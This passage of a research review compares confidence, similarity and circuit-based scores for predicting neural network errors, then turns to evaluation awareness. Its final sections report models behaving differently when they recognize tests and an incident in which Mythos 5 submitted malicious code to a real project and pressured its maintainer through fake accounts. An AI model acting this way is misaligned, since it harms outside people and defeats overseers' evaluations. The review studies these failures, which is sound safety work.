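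Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, compared similarity scores with confidence scores on inputs from a new distribution. They trained four digit classifiers on one collection of handwritten digits and tested them on another, where accuracy ranged from 72.9% to 95.7%. They sorted the new images by each score and measured how early the errors appeared. A perfect order would score 100, and a random order between about 51 and 58, depending on the network's error rate.

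Sorting inputs by how spread out the predicted probabilities were, a form of confidence, scored 94.8, 91.1, 89.3 and 87.9 on the four networks. Sorting them by surprise at the last layer scored 94.3, 91.0, 89.0 and 88.1. Surprise gave one of the better results for a similarity score, since it predicted errors on new data without having been fitted to any, but it offered almost no advantage over the simpler measure.

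Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained 100 copies of a digit classifier to check how stable the surprise adequacy score is. For detecting adversarial images, the AUROC of the density version varied between 0.882 and 0.963 across copies that differed only in the randomness of training. Their tests measured whether the score could separate altered images from unaltered ones, regardless of whether the classifier classified them correctly.

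Weiss and Tonella (2022) then measured errors directly in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*. They trained 100 models for each of four tasks and tested them on ordinary inputs and on a mixture of ordinary and corrupted ones. The table shows how early the inputs that the models got wrong came when each score was used to order the inputs. A random order would get about 50%.

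| Test set | Surprise, distance version | Surprise, Mahalanobis version | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 92.5% | 89.9% | 98.2% |
| Digits, some corrupted | 69.7% | 68.6% | 88.1% |
| Clothing | 76.7% | 64.3% | 86.4% |
| Clothing, some corrupted | 71.5% | 64.3% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.2% | 56.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, some corrupted | 57.9% | 53.0% | 68.8% |
| Film reviews | 66.2% | 65.8% | 73.5% |
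| Film reviews, some corrupted | 65.2% | 64.1% | 68.9% |

Confidence did better on all eight test sets. Weiss and Tonella avoided adversarial images because an attack usually stops changing an image once the label flips, which leaves the confidence low and the error easy to catch. The distance version also took 1,060 seconds to sort a set of digits, while confidence took about one second. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022) reports that Axis Communications compared surprise adequacy with other measures and chose a different one, partly because surprise adequacy did not scale to its data.

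### Deciding when to trust a language model's answer

With language models, there is less reason to expect confidence to predict errors better than distance does, because a long answer has a probability for every token, and most of those tokens may have little to do with whether the answer is right. But earlier distance scores did much worse than trivial baselines when used to decide which generated answers to reject, according to *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025).

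Vazhentsev and colleagues compute the Mahalanobis distance from each token of an answer to a reference set of tokens from good answers, then average the distances over the answer. They report that this average performs on par with or better than the best existing methods. In their main method, they train a linear regression to predict an answer's quality from its distances at all layers, and in some versions they add the probability of the whole answer. They tested this method on 11 datasets, including summaries, medical questions and mathematics problems, and report large gains over existing methods and good results on unfamiliar kinds of data. But the regression is trained on examples of bad answers, so its success does not show that closeness alone predicts correctness.

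*LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for closeness. It uses 300 templates for problems in school mathematics, finance and engineering. Each template fixes the reasoning and varies the names, numbers and other details. In one, someone peels and cooks a quantity of shrimp or onions, and the model has to work out the total time. Language models solved 1,000 generated versions of each problem step by step.

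The reference set for a problem is 200 correct answers to other versions of it. Mondorf and colleagues average the activations over an answer's tokens, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and measure the Mahalanobis distance between that average and the reference set. They compare this distance with two measures of confidence. Perplexity is high when the model gave its own tokens low probabilities, and self-certainty is high when the model strongly favored a few possible next tokens. The table gives AUROCs for separating Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from its right ones.

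| Score | School mathematics | Finance | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Distance to the 10th-nearest correct answer | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Fewest token edits from a correct answer | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Self-certainty | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The Mahalanobis distance predicted errors much better than both measures of confidence. But counting the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the answer into a known correct one worked nearly as well, without using the network's internals. Much of what the Mahalanobis distance detects is therefore visible in the text. If all correct solutions to a problem follow the same steps, an answer that departs from those steps is probably wrong. When the Mahalanobis distance was moderate, the errors were typically small arithmetic mistakes, while the largest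 distances often came with severe failures.

An AUROC of 0.80 also leaves many errors undetected. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and the scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread. A threshold that accepts 95% of the right answers would also accept about 68% of the wrong ones, so the error rate among accepted answers would fall only from 20% to about 15%. A stricter threshold could reduce it to about 5.5%, but would reject half of the right answers.

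The reference answers came from the same template as the new problem, so the experiment does not show whether the distance works on a new kind of problem. Perplexity and self-certainty may also be weak baselines. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measure confidence from the probability of a classification label or, for longer answers, from the model's "Yes" or "No" when asked whether its own answer is correct. For Qwen3-4B, the average AUROC of this measure was 0.806, rising to 0.879 after fine-tuning on example answers. The tasks differ from those of Mondorf and colleagues, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a better measure of confidence could match the distance. Xie and colleagues also found that two common methods of training on rewards or preferences made confidence less reliable, so distances might be more useful for models trained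 that way.

### One word behind most of GPT-2's failures

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for internal signs of failure in GPT-2 Small. They used the recipient task, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). The model has to name Mary when John gives something to her. It was right on 239 of 300 prompts (79.7%). Its error rate is below 1% when it is scored only on which of the two names it prefers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, which may partly explain their higher error rate.

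They recorded 24,576 sparse autoencoder features at a middle layer and compared how strongly each was active on failed and successful prompts. The feature that differed most was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes, because in some prompts John handed over "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with keys and on 19 of the 255 prompts with one of seven other objects.

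The feature does not seem to cause the failures. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed it, accuracy on the prompts with keys fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. When they generated new sets of prompts with four other random seeds, the model still failed on at least 75% of those with keys, but a different feature ranked first each time.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi also trained classifiers to predict failure. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature had an AUROC of 0.839, while searching the prompts for the word "keys" would have given 0.838. Using the 100 features that differed most raised the AUROC to 0.927, and using the raw activations gave 0.929, so the autoencoder made the signal easier to interpret but not more accurate. All of these classifiers learned from labeled failures and were tested on the same kind of prompts they were trained on. Moghadasi and Ghaderi did not compare the classifiers with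 the model's confidence.

If the tested set had contained only the seven objects other than keys, a similarity score that counts new features would probably have flagged the prompts with keys, correctly. But if the tested set had left out flowers instead, the same score would probably have flagged the prompts with flowers, although none of the seven objects had a failure rate above 16.2%. Telling which of the two unfamiliar words has the high failure rate requires seeing the failures themselves.

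### How close the experiments come to the user's situation

The table compares the experiments that measured errors, according to the conditions a user would face.

| Experiment | Built without the model's errors | New distribution | Compared with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance | Yes | Yes | Worse, except on most tests with new classes |
| Guérin and colleagues, perfect detector | Yes, but it uses the true source of each image | Yes | Not compared |
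| Kim and colleagues, accuracy by surprise | Yes | No | Not compared |
| Byun and colleagues | Yes | Yes | About equal |
| Weiss and Tonella | Yes | Yes, corrupted inputs | Worse on all eight test sets |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues, with regression | No | Yes | Better, but some versions include confidence |
| Mondorf and colleagues | Mostly; initial experiments guided the choice of layer | No | Better than perplexity and self-certainty |
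| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | No | No | Not compared |

In these experiments, a similarity score built without data on the model's errors predicted errors on a new distribution clearly better than confidence did only when the new images belonged to classes the model had no label for. For language models, the most encouraging result comes from tests on new versions of problems the model had already solved.

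Similarity may be more useful for deciding when to trust another score. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained ten language models to predict their own accuracy, using five datasets, and tested them on 38,581 questions. The models' stated confidence tracked their true accuracy on questions similar to at least one training question, but on questions unlike all the training questions it tracked how consistently the model gave the same answer. A model that repeats a wrong answer would then report high confidence. A user could therefore rely on the trained confidence for questions similar to the training questions and check other answers by other means, even if similarity itself is a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

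## Whether stable circuits predict performance on new kinds of input

Several studies test whether a model that uses much the same circuit for different kinds of input also does better on new kinds. This is an easier question than whether a score can separate a model's errors from its correct answers one input at a time. Most of the studies compare groups of inputs or whole models, and they usually describe the result as a prediction. To justify that description, researchers should choose a score before they see the accuracy it is meant to predict, then test it on groups or models that weren't used to design it. They should also check whether something simpler, such as input length, predicts the accuracy just as well.

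### Addition with numbers of different lengths

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, calls a model's circuit stable if it stays similar across the subtasks of a task. Instead of keeping some edges and dropping the rest, Sun gives every edge an importance score:

c(e) = average of [L(model without edge e) − L(full model)].

L measures performance, and the average is over the prompts in one subtask. The complete list of scores is a *soft circuit*, which avoids the arbitrary cutoff that decides which edges belong to an ordinary circuit. Gemma 2 2B has more than 79,000 edges, and Sun estimates their scores with EAP-IG. The similarity of two subtasks is the rank correlation between their lists of scores.

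Sun sorted addition problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed roughly five groups: equal lengths, lengths that differ by one digit, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a single-digit second number. Sun then tested Gemma on 1,000 problems from each subtask. Accuracy tended to be higher when the first number was longer, and reversing the two lengths could change it by more than 20 percentage points. A model that had learned that a + b = b + a could avoid this gap by swapping the numbers, so Sun reads the different circuits as a sign that Gemma has not learned this rule.

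The grouping depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks form one group, and 80% of the groups appear between 0.58 and 0.79. A correlation of 0.6 is a loose standard for calling two circuits equivalent. If circuit A correlates at 0.6 with circuit B, and B at 0.6 with circuit C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as −0.28.

The accuracy gap is consistent with the circuits, but it is too strong to say that the circuits predict it. The similarity between two circuits is the same in both directions, so it cannot be used to predict which order of lengths the model will handle more accurately. Sun does not report a correlation between circuit similarity and accuracy gaps over the 64 subtasks, and used only one model. Nothing in the paper suggests that Sun chose the threshold before measuring accuracy.

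Operand length could explain both the circuits and the accuracy. For two of the groups, Sun fitted accuracy with the formula

accuracy = b − c × 0.95^(ax),

where x is the total number of digits and a, b and c are fitted constants. It explained over 99% of the variation. A close fit is easy to get with three constants and about eight subtasks per group. The 0.95, which stands for the accuracy on single-digit sums, does no work either, because adjusting a turns it into any other rate. More importantly, the formula contains nothing about circuits. A better test would hold length fixed, for example by comparing sums that require carrying with sums of the same length that don't, or would compare many models on the same subtasks.

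### Logic and sports questions

In Sun's second case, a small language model, phi-1.5, evaluates logical expressions. Extra parentheses never change the answer when "not" is the only operator. Yet the model's circuits for expressions with and without parentheses differed significantly, and adding parentheses lowered accuracy by 40%.

Once an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change its value. For example, "not (True and False)" is true, while "not True and False" is false. The circuits differed here too, but accuracy stayed about the same, and the result was similar when Sun added "or". Sun argues that a good model should change its circuit when the order of evaluation can change. This is reasonable, but a changed circuit therefore accompanied a large loss of accuracy in one case and not in two others. Only someone who knew how the task should be solved could have predicted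 which change would accompany the loss.

In the third case, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B judged statements about sports, such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" (he is a soccer player). Prompting the models to reason step by step raised both their accuracy and the stability of their circuits. But Sun split the questions into five parts at random, so stability here measures how much the estimated circuit varies between samples of the same kind of question, as Sun acknowledges, and not whether the circuit stays the same for a different kind. Longer answers might also make the estimates less noisy, since each contributes more tokens. Two models with two styles of prompt give only four pairs of stability and accuracy values.

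### Testing one prompt for the usual mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predict errors on individual prompts. They first hypothesize an intermediate value that the model computes, which in the recipient task is whether the right name comes first or second. They then use interchange tests on prompts the model answered correctly to find the part of the activation that carries this value.

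They turn this into two scores:

- *Counterfactual simulation* copies the part from the new prompt into several prompts that the model answered correctly, and measures how reliably the answers change as expected. If the new prompt's value is "second", each of the other prompts should now produce its own second name.
- *Value probing* trains a classifier to read the value from the activations on correctly answered prompts. The score for a new prompt is the probability of the classifier's top choice, so this method needs no swapping.

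Huang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on five tasks: the recipient task, judging whether a price lies between two limits, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to pretend not to know about Harry Potter. They changed the prompts in ten ways that left the task the same, deliberately choosing changes that lowered the model's accuracy.

The table gives AUROCs for seven of the ten alterations. For each alteration, the confidence column shows the best result from four versions of the measure, which favors confidence in the comparison. The probe was trained on answers to ordinary prompts, each labeled right or wrong.

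| Alteration | Confidence | Probe trained on errors | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Two example cities, both in Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Misleading extra exam option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Longer Harry Potter passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
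| Reworded Harry Potter request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten alterations, and value probing was usually worse. On unaltered prompts, simulation did better than confidence on four tasks but not on the exam questions (0.785 compared with 0.810). The only known mechanism for the exam questions concerns their multiple-choice format.

Simulation's advantage over confidence appeared mainly when altering the prompt substantially lowered the model's accuracy. In one series, the prompt gave two example cities from the same country before asking about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and the AUROC was 0.933 for confidence and 0.932 for simulation. With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72%, and the AUROC fell to 0.739 for confidence but was still 0.931 for simulation.

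This experiment comes closest to testing the transfer claim, among those on errors in single inputs, because its prompts differ from the reference prompts and the score predicts errors better than confidence does. But the benefit to a user would vary a lot. Under the same assumptions as before (normally distributed scores and a threshold that accepts 95% of the right answers), the error rate among accepted answers would fall from 17% to about 0.3% with Chinese names. With the other currency, it would fall from 9% to about 5.5%, compared with 8.4% using confidence. As with the quirky models, the user would also have to set the threshold on familiar prompts, and it might not work as well on new ones.

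The method requires someone who already knows roughly how the model solves the task. In the recipient task, Huang and colleagues infer the expected position either from the model's answer or from the prompt. Inferring it from the prompt means working out the right answer, which would make the prediction unnecessary. They also chose which layers to use by AUROC on ordinary prompts, half of which the model had answered wrongly, so the score depends partly on data about errors. The score can also be high when the model is wrong. If the model places a city in the wrong country but passes that country on to its answer in the usual way, the swaps will still work.

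### Predicting which rule a model will follow

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably predict how it will behave. But Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found features that predict behavior even where removing them does not show that the model relies on them. They predicted how each model would behave overall, rather than how a model would handle a particular input.

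Researchers trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid, using only strings that two rules label the same way. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to have an opening partner before it. The string "(())" passes both rules and "(((" fails both. The string "())(" passes only the counting rule, and the models saw no such strings in training.

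Every model was at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On 1,000 strings of the new kind, 66 models followed the counting rule every time, while 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 classified the strings by their first symbol alone. These models could not have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the invalid ones. A model can therefore process new inputs with a mechanism that its behavior on tested inputs did not reveal.

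To predict the rule, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, at the end of a familiar string, distinguish the positions where closing parentheses so far outnumber opening ones. They counted a head if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. Of all the models that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head.

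On models held out for testing, the heads predicted which models were nesting models with an AUROC of 0.85. The training settings alone (number of layers, heads per layer, and the strength of a penalty on large weights) reached 0.95. But for models whose combination of depth and penalty was missing from the data used for fitting, the settings reached only 0.54, close to guessing, while the heads reached 0.73.

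A classifier that used general attention statistics, with no reference to nesting, did slightly better than the heads in both tests, at 0.88 and 0.75. So understanding what the heads do made the prediction easier to interpret but not more accurate. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* argues for such system-level measurements because reconstructing circuits often gives poor warning of failures.

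In a second experiment, 79 language models turned statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that has learned the structure of the sentence moves "does" to the front, while one that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb moves "doesn't". All 79 models had the same training settings, so these could not explain their differences. Heads that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted which rule a model had learned, with an AUROC of 0.76.

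Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads cause the behavior by forcing all heads to spread their attention evenly. In the question models, doing this to the predictive heads changed behavior on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. In the parentheses models, the effect depended on the type of head. Some heads always attend to the positions that break the nesting rule, and models with these heads followed the rule less after the change. Other heads switch their attention depending on how the string ends, and models with these heads followed the rule more after the change, so the heads may have been interfering with it.

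That result depends on sorting the heads by their behavior on the new strings. When Li and colleagues sorted them by their behavior on familiar strings, the only kind a user would have, the change tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The evidence against a causal role is therefore mixed for the parentheses models and clearer for the question models.

The experiment gives a stronger reason for caution about removal tests. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings correlated at just 0.24. A user who disables a head and sees no change on the tested set could therefore be wrong to conclude that the head doesn't matter for new inputs.

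### Ranking image classifiers before use

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compare circuits across styles of image. Their main dataset contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They train classifiers on three of the styles, extract a circuit for each class in each style, and compute

score = average similarity of same-class circuits − average similarity of different-class circuits.

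Suppose the circuits for dogs in photographs and in cartoons have a similarity of 0.8, those for horses have a similarity of 0.6, and dog–horse pairs average 0.3. The score is the same-animal average minus the dog–horse average, or 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Computing it doesn't require images in the fourth style.

Across 48 classifiers, the score's rank correlation with accuracy on the missing style was 0.88, compared with 0.73 for the obvious alternative, accuracy on held-out images in the familiar styles. On two larger datasets, the score's correlations were 0.82 and 0.79, compared with 0.68 and 0.62 for held-out accuracy. CKA reached only 0.58 on the first dataset, but Banerjee and colleagues computed it from summaries of the circuits instead of from ordinary activations, so this result is weak evidence about CKA as people normally use it.

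The score may predict accuracy partly because both depend on the training method. Classifiers trained to rely on patterns common to all styles had higher scores and higher accuracy than those trained in the standard way. The score still ranked architectures well among classifiers trained by the same method, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96. However, the comparison of predictors omits the training settings, which were the strongest baseline for the parentheses models.

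Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking of classifiers by score converges to their true ranking by accuracy as the number of sampled styles grows. The proof assumes the relation in question, that more accurate classifiers have higher average scores, so the support for that relation is mainly experimental.

*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses both choosing a model before deployment and monitoring its performance afterwards. In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison, the monitoring measure had a correlation of 0.98 on the first dataset, but it requires unlabeled images in the new style and calibration data that covers such shifts in style.

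### From a ranking of models to a decision about one input

Suppose three classifiers label 90%, 80% and 60% of sketches correctly, and a circuit score ranks them in that order. Its rank correlation with accuracy is 1, but the score cannot identify the 10% of sketches that the best classifier gets wrong, because each classifier has one score for all sketches. A user relying on the score can only accept all of a classifier's answers or none. Scores for groups of inputs have the same limitation within each group. Even if circuits did show that addition is harder with one order of operand lengths, they would not show which sums the model gets wrong.

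If a model followed its rule strictly, knowing the rule would be enough to predict its output on each new input. But only three of the 270 parentheses models rejected every new string, and Li and colleagues' 96% counts any model that rejected more than half. That percentage is also a frequency among models trained on the same task. Someone using a single large language model seldom has hundreds of similar models whose behavior on the new inputs is already known, and so cannot check whether an internal sign means the same thing in that model.

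The studies also differ in what a user would need to have in hand.

| Study | What gets a score | Number of models | Needed from the new kind of input | Simpler predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, addition | Pair of subtasks | 1 | Prompts and correct answers | Not compared, but length alone fits accuracy in two groups |
| Huang and colleagues | One prompt | 1 in the tests with altered prompts | The prompt itself | Confidence, usually worse |
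| Li and colleagues, parentheses | One model | 270 | Nothing for the new model, but known outcomes for earlier ones | Training settings, better unless the settings are new |
| Banerjee and colleagues | One model | 48 | Nothing, but training data in several styles | Accuracy on familiar styles, worse |

Sun's method needs the correct answers because it measures each edge's effect on later digits after supplying the correct earlier ones. Someone with those answers could measure the model's accuracy directly. The two model-level methods are more useful before deployment, when no new inputs have arrived. Banerjee and colleagues recommend theirs for choosing between models, alongside ordinary validation, and warn that a high score is not evidence that any individual prediction is correct. Only counterfactual simulation works from a single new prompt and the model's response to it, which is what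 a user has when deciding whether to accept an answer. It works best on tasks whose mechanism researchers have already worked out.

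## Language models that can tell tests from real use

The altered prompts in Huang and colleagues' experiments differed visibly from the familiar ones, for example in language or currency. But a test prompt and a real one may differ only in a small cue, such as an implausible company name, that leads the model to represent one of them as a test. Researchers call the ability to recognize tests *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its test results overstate how well it will behave in real use.

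Similarity measures work badly when a model can tell tests from real use. Feature overlap hardly falls when a single feature differs. The difference can also affect every new input at once, because only the tested inputs are tests. A score that misses the difference then accepts every new input, while one that detects it may reject them all. Variance-weighted distance might reject them all if the tested inputs hardly vary in how test-like they seem. Calibration cannot fix this, since the calibration inputs are tests too.

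In practice, tests and real use overlap. People send chatbots questions that read like exam problems, and some tests resemble ordinary requests. To find out how much this matters, researchers have to locate the model's representation of being tested and measure whether changing it changes the model's behavior.

### Finding the representation

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They started from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic. In one pair, for example, one prompt contains "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". If a(x) is the activation at the last token of prompt x, at one layer, the direction and the score are

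v = (1/16) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, real) − a(xᵢ, test)] and s(x) = a(x) · v/‖v‖.

A higher score means the activation looks more like those from real use. Heidari and colleagues used the score to separate messages people had sent to ChatGPT from prompts in MASK, a test of honesty. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model, and a control with random directions suggested that this separation was specific to v. At some other layers the AUROC was below 0.5, so the same method can produce a direction that tends to score test prompts higher than real messages.

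Random directions do not rule out the simpler explanation that the score responds to how test questions are formatted. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and purpose separately. When real-use prompts were in a benchmark's format, ordinary probes classified more than 94% of them as tests. Probes trained on pairs in which format and purpose were unrelated did learn to distinguish tests from real use. Heidari and colleagues' matched pairs should give similar protection against format effects, but the messages and MASK prompts they used to measure the AUROC still differed in topic, style and length.

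Both of Devbunova's probes also classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench, two well-known sets of harmful requests, as real use. The models may not represent these prompts as tests, or the probes may fail to detect when they do. A user could not tell which from the probe's score alone.

A model's written answers are a poor substitute for an internal measurement. Heidari and colleagues had another language model rate each answer from 0 (no sign that the model recognized a test) to 3 (it adapted its answer to one). At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the MASK prompts got a 0. The ratings had a rank correlation of less than 0.19 with the internal score at every layer, and in four of the six models a random direction correlated with the ratings at least as strongly.

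### Changing it

*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. Heidari and colleagues steered four of their models toward the test side of v, one layer at a time. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) steered other models along directions they found with a similar method from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). The table gives the largest effects.

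| Model | Layers steered | What the researchers measured | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Signs of recognizing a test, 0 to 3 | +1.5 |
| Olmo3-7B | 1 | Same | +0.7 |
| Olmo3-32B | 1 | Same | +0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B and Qwen3 8B | 1 | AUROC of the model's own verdicts on whether a conversation is a test | 0.017 or less |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | Same | −0.123 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | Share of harmful requests that succeed | 7.5 percentage points either way |

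The first three rows are the weakest evidence about behavior, because they concern only what the models wrote about being tested. Heidari and colleagues used random controls for the probe and its correlation with the ratings, but not for the steering. The strongest steering added a vector as long as an average activation, which may push the model into states that no ordinary prompt produces. On the fourth model, Qwen3-32B, the effects were irregular and many settings produced empty answers.

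The last row is better evidence because it measures whether the model complied with harmful requests, and random vectors reproduced none of the effect. The 7.5-point difference is 15 of the 200 requests. Surprisingly, Llama became safer when steered toward real use and less safe when steered toward a test, so this model might look less safe than it is on tests it recognizes.

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same harmful requests with and without an added sentence, which either mentioned a grader or described the situation as real. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader, and 12.2% of those described as real. The two opposite messages therefore reduced compliance by similar amounts, whereas steering in opposite directions had opposite effects. The averages cover many models and the steering results only one, but adding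 a sentence about testing is evidently not interchangeable with steering along a direction labeled "test".

An internal score can also stay the same while the model's answers change. Nayan and colleagues reworded questions that ask a model whether it is currently under its developer's oversight. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording still separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

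Larger models may respond more strongly to steering. Nayan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering QwQ-32B could raise the share of its answers that mentioned a test from 17.8% to 58.0% or lower it to 0.8%. According to Heidari and colleagues, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI report evaluation awareness in their models. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

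### Telling a model that the target is real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise, and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. This incident was the most severe case, but Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

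Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether correcting this description would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person and the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses to its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the exercise.

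After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds more often than it answered that it would not be. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A model can therefore behave the same way even when it is told something different. Sixteen additions to the summary would probably change many of the active features, since adding just the word "Prompt:" did so in Mei and Ma's tests. A user who relied on feature overlap might then treat the edited summary as unfamiliar, even though the attack rate was the same. A seventeenth addition cut the rate from 100% to 12%, but there is no evidence that it changed the activations more than the first sixteen did.

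Five other models also often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. The gap depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

The replay does not show whether Mythos 5 represented the maintainer as real and attacked anyway, or represented the maintainer as simulated despite the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues rely on its actions, written reasoning and answers, and note that the last two are hard to verify. They suspect motivated reasoning. For example, the model treated a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If steering the model to suppress a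 representation of "simulated" stopped the attacks, the second explanation would be more likely.

Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which it had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic, too, found Mythos 5's reasoning biased toward treating its targets as simulated.

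### Safer models that recognize the test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios that offered a similar opportunity. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Three later Anthropic models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 1% or less.

These low rates may not carry over to real use. The later models also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. If recognition explains it, the low rates would apply only to situations that the models represent as tests.

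The problem differs for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included a statement that the responses it received were fabricated. They were fabricated, so the model might behave better when the responses are real.

### Comparisons between tests and real use

No published study appears to have computed a similarity score between safety tests and real use of the same model, then checked whether the score predicts a difference in behavior. Heidari and colleagues came closest. They compared activations for benchmark prompts and real messages, but did not measure whether the models behaved differently on the two.

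Other comparisons use the text instead of the tested model's activations. Kaur used a separate, small language model to convert prompts to vectors. Prompts from two safety benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.19 to each other and 0.055 to real users' queries. As Kaur points out, the benchmarks could still be close to what real attackers send. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked a model to tell test transcripts from real coding sessions. This tests whether the model can find a difference when asked to look for one.

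Another approach is to make the tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) builds tests from de-identified ChatGPT conversations and uses them to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that models show evaluation awareness about as often on such tests as on real traffic. Realistic tests could make estimates of the overall failure rate more trustworthy, but they do not show which new inputs a model handles differently from the tested ones.

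### What a useful comparison would measure

Real conversations differ from tests in topic, length and style, and most of these differences may not matter for the tested behavior. A comparison should count a difference in activations only as far as interventions show that it changes what the model does. For small differences, one could estimate

change in failure rate ≈ Σₖ βₖΔₖ.

Here Δₖ is how much further, on average, activations from real use lie along direction k than activations from tests, and βₖ is how much the failure rate changes per unit of steering along that direction.

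Suppose steering by 10 units toward real use raises the failure rate by 7.5 percentage points, so β is 0.75 points per unit. If real prompts lie 2 units further along this direction than tests, the expected rise is 1.5 points. If they also differ from tests by 50 units in a perpendicular direction that reflects only topic, the overall distance is about 50 units. Choosing tests on the same topics would reduce the distance to 2 units, but the expected rise would still be 1.5 points.

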